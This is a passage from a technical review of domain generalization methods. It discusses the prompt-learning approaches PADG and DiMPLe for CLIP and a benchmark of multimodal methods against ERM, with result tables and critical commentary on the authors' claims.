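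3. With the text prompts fixed, PADG learns two sets of image prompts. One produces vectors that match the class texts, and the other produces vectors that match the domain texts.
4. PADG freezes the domain-specific prompts and trains the invariant image prompts further on altered features. It changes the mean and spread of each channel by mixing in values from other pictures, and searches for the mixture that most increases the loss. The prompts then have to classify both the original and the altered version correctly.

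In step 3, a confusion loss keeps domain information out of the invariant vector:

−(1/N) Σ_m log p_m.

Here N is the number of training domains and p_m is the probability that the vector matches the text for domain m. The loss is lowest when all N domains are equally likely. With three domains, this minimum is 1.10, compared with a loss of 1.61 if the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another loss keeps the vector close to CLIP's original one.

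At test time, PADG adds back some domain-specific information. It compares the picture's domain-specific vector with the average vector for each class in each training domain and combines the result with the invariant prediction. Similarity to sketches can therefore help PADG classify a rough doodle.

The language model contributes knowledge that the training domains may lack. Cows might stand on grass in every training picture, but a description of a cow can still leave the grass out. This could help with non-robust features that no training domain exposes. However, the losses only pull the picture's vector towards the description's vector, so the image encoder can still use grass to produce a matching vector. The confusion loss, like DANN, cannot detect a feature whose overall distribution is the same in every domain.

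All reported scores use a CLIP ViT-B/16. DPR is the earlier conference version of PADG, without step 4. SIMPLE+ is the strongest competing method on average.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.2% | 81.7% | 82.0% | 33.4% | 57.5% | 70.2% |
| ERM | 93.7% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 52.3% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| SIMPLE+ | 99.0% | 82.7% | 87.7% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 78.1% |
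| DPR | 97.5% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 57.1% | 62.1% | 77.8% |
| PADG | 97.8% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 59.3% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

PADG beats ERM by 6.5 points on average, but zero-shot CLIP also beats ERM on three of the datasets. PADG's average gain over the better of these two baselines on each dataset is 4.6 points. It leads SIMPLE+ by only 0.6 points on average. SIMPLE+ does better on PACS and Office-Home, although Cheng and colleagues claim the best results on all five datasets. The second training stage (step 4) seems to add about 0.9 points to DPR on average, and 2.2 on Terra Incognita.

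*DiMPLe* uses a more direct split. Rahman, Yaqub and Mahapatra (2025), in *DiMPLe*, add learned prompts to both encoders, then pass each encoder's output through two linear layers. One layer produces "invariant" features and the other "spurious" ones. Training minimises a single joint loss with three parts:

- a classification loss that matches the invariant image features to the invariant text features of the right class;
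- a penalty that pushes predictions from the spurious features towards equal probabilities for all classes;
- a penalty on statistical dependence between the invariant and spurious features within each class, applied to images and texts separately.

They also tried making the split in the prompts, with one template about "core and invariant features" of a class and another about features that "keep changing". This version did worse than splitting the encoders' outputs.

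This loss, like the entropy loss in Feature Alignment and Restoration, uses no domain labels, so the invariant part can keep a non-robust feature that predicts the class in training, such as colour in Colored MNIST. The spurious part could satisfy both penalties by holding irrelevant details.

The largest reported gains are on new classes, not new domains. After training on 16 pictures per class, DiMPLe averaged 76.1% on the training classes of eleven datasets and 73.4% on their other classes. These scores are 15.3 and 44.3 points above those of CoOp-OOD, an earlier method that separates only image features. But CoOp-OOD did far worse than the CLIP model it started from. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, which scored 69.3% and 74.2%, DiMPLe gained 6.8 points on the training classes and lost 0.9 on the others.

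The test on new domains gives a similar picture. The models trained on ImageNet and then classified four variants of it.

| Test data | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp-OOD | DiMPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 60.8% | 34.5% | 61.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.2% | 24.1% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 47.8% | 25.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renderings) | 74.0% | 27.8% | 73.9% |

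DiMPLe roughly doubles the accuracy of CoOp-OOD but falls below zero-shot CLIP on three of the four ImageNet variants. On ImageNet itself, it beats CLIP by 3.0 points. Its gains over CLIP are therefore mostly on familiar data, which is weak evidence that its invariant features are robust. The results on CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender, are more favourable. DiMPLe reached 70.0% accuracy on the worst group without group labels in training, compared with 31.1% for CoOp-OOD. Rahman and colleagues give no zero-shot score for this test.

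### Do specialised methods beat ERM on multimodal data?

Multimodal models combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, using action recognition, fault diagnosis in motors and sentiment analysis. They trained 7,402 networks, gave every method the same data splits and tuning budget, and selected models by training-domain validation. They conclude that the specialised methods offer "only marginal improvements" over ERM and that none is best in every case.

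The table shows three of the eight methods. MBCD balances how much the network learns from each input type. MOOSA adds tasks such as reconstructing the features of one input type from those of another. JAT uses gradient reversal, as DANN does, to remove domain information from the features of each input type and from the combined features. The oracle trains on the test domain.

| Data | ERM | MBCD | MOOSA | JAT | Oracle |
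|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (cooking actions, video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| HAC (actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound) | 68.9% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 69.8% | 92.8% |
| HUST (motor faults, vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 69.1% | 78.2% | 70.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

"Marginal" fairly describes the sentiment results, but not MOOSA's 8.3-point gain on motor faults. The finding that method rankings change between tasks is better supported. MBCD is the best method on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound, but does worse than ERM on motor faults and sentiment.

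Some specialised methods also do better on average than the conclusion suggests. Dong and colleagues report ten average accuracies for training on several domains: four combinations of inputs for each of the two action datasets, one for motor faults and one for sentiment. MOOSA, JAT and a third method, CMRF, beat ERM in all ten. JAT's gains are 0.5 to 4.1 points, so adversarial matching of domains can give a small but consistent improvement here. But eight of the ten averages come from the same two datasets, so they are not independent tests.

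A large CLIP model, used zero-shot, scored 91.1% on HAC, 20 points above the best specialised method in the table and close to the oracle, but it scored 33.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, far below ERM. The specialised methods used smaller backbones, so the HAC result does not show that they would be useless with a stronger one. The domains in HAC differ mainly in the visual style of familiar actions, which web images cover well. EPIC-Kitchens requires a model to tell apart similar actions filmed from the cook's point of view. Training on the task's own domains still helps a lot there, as it does with the wildlife cameras.
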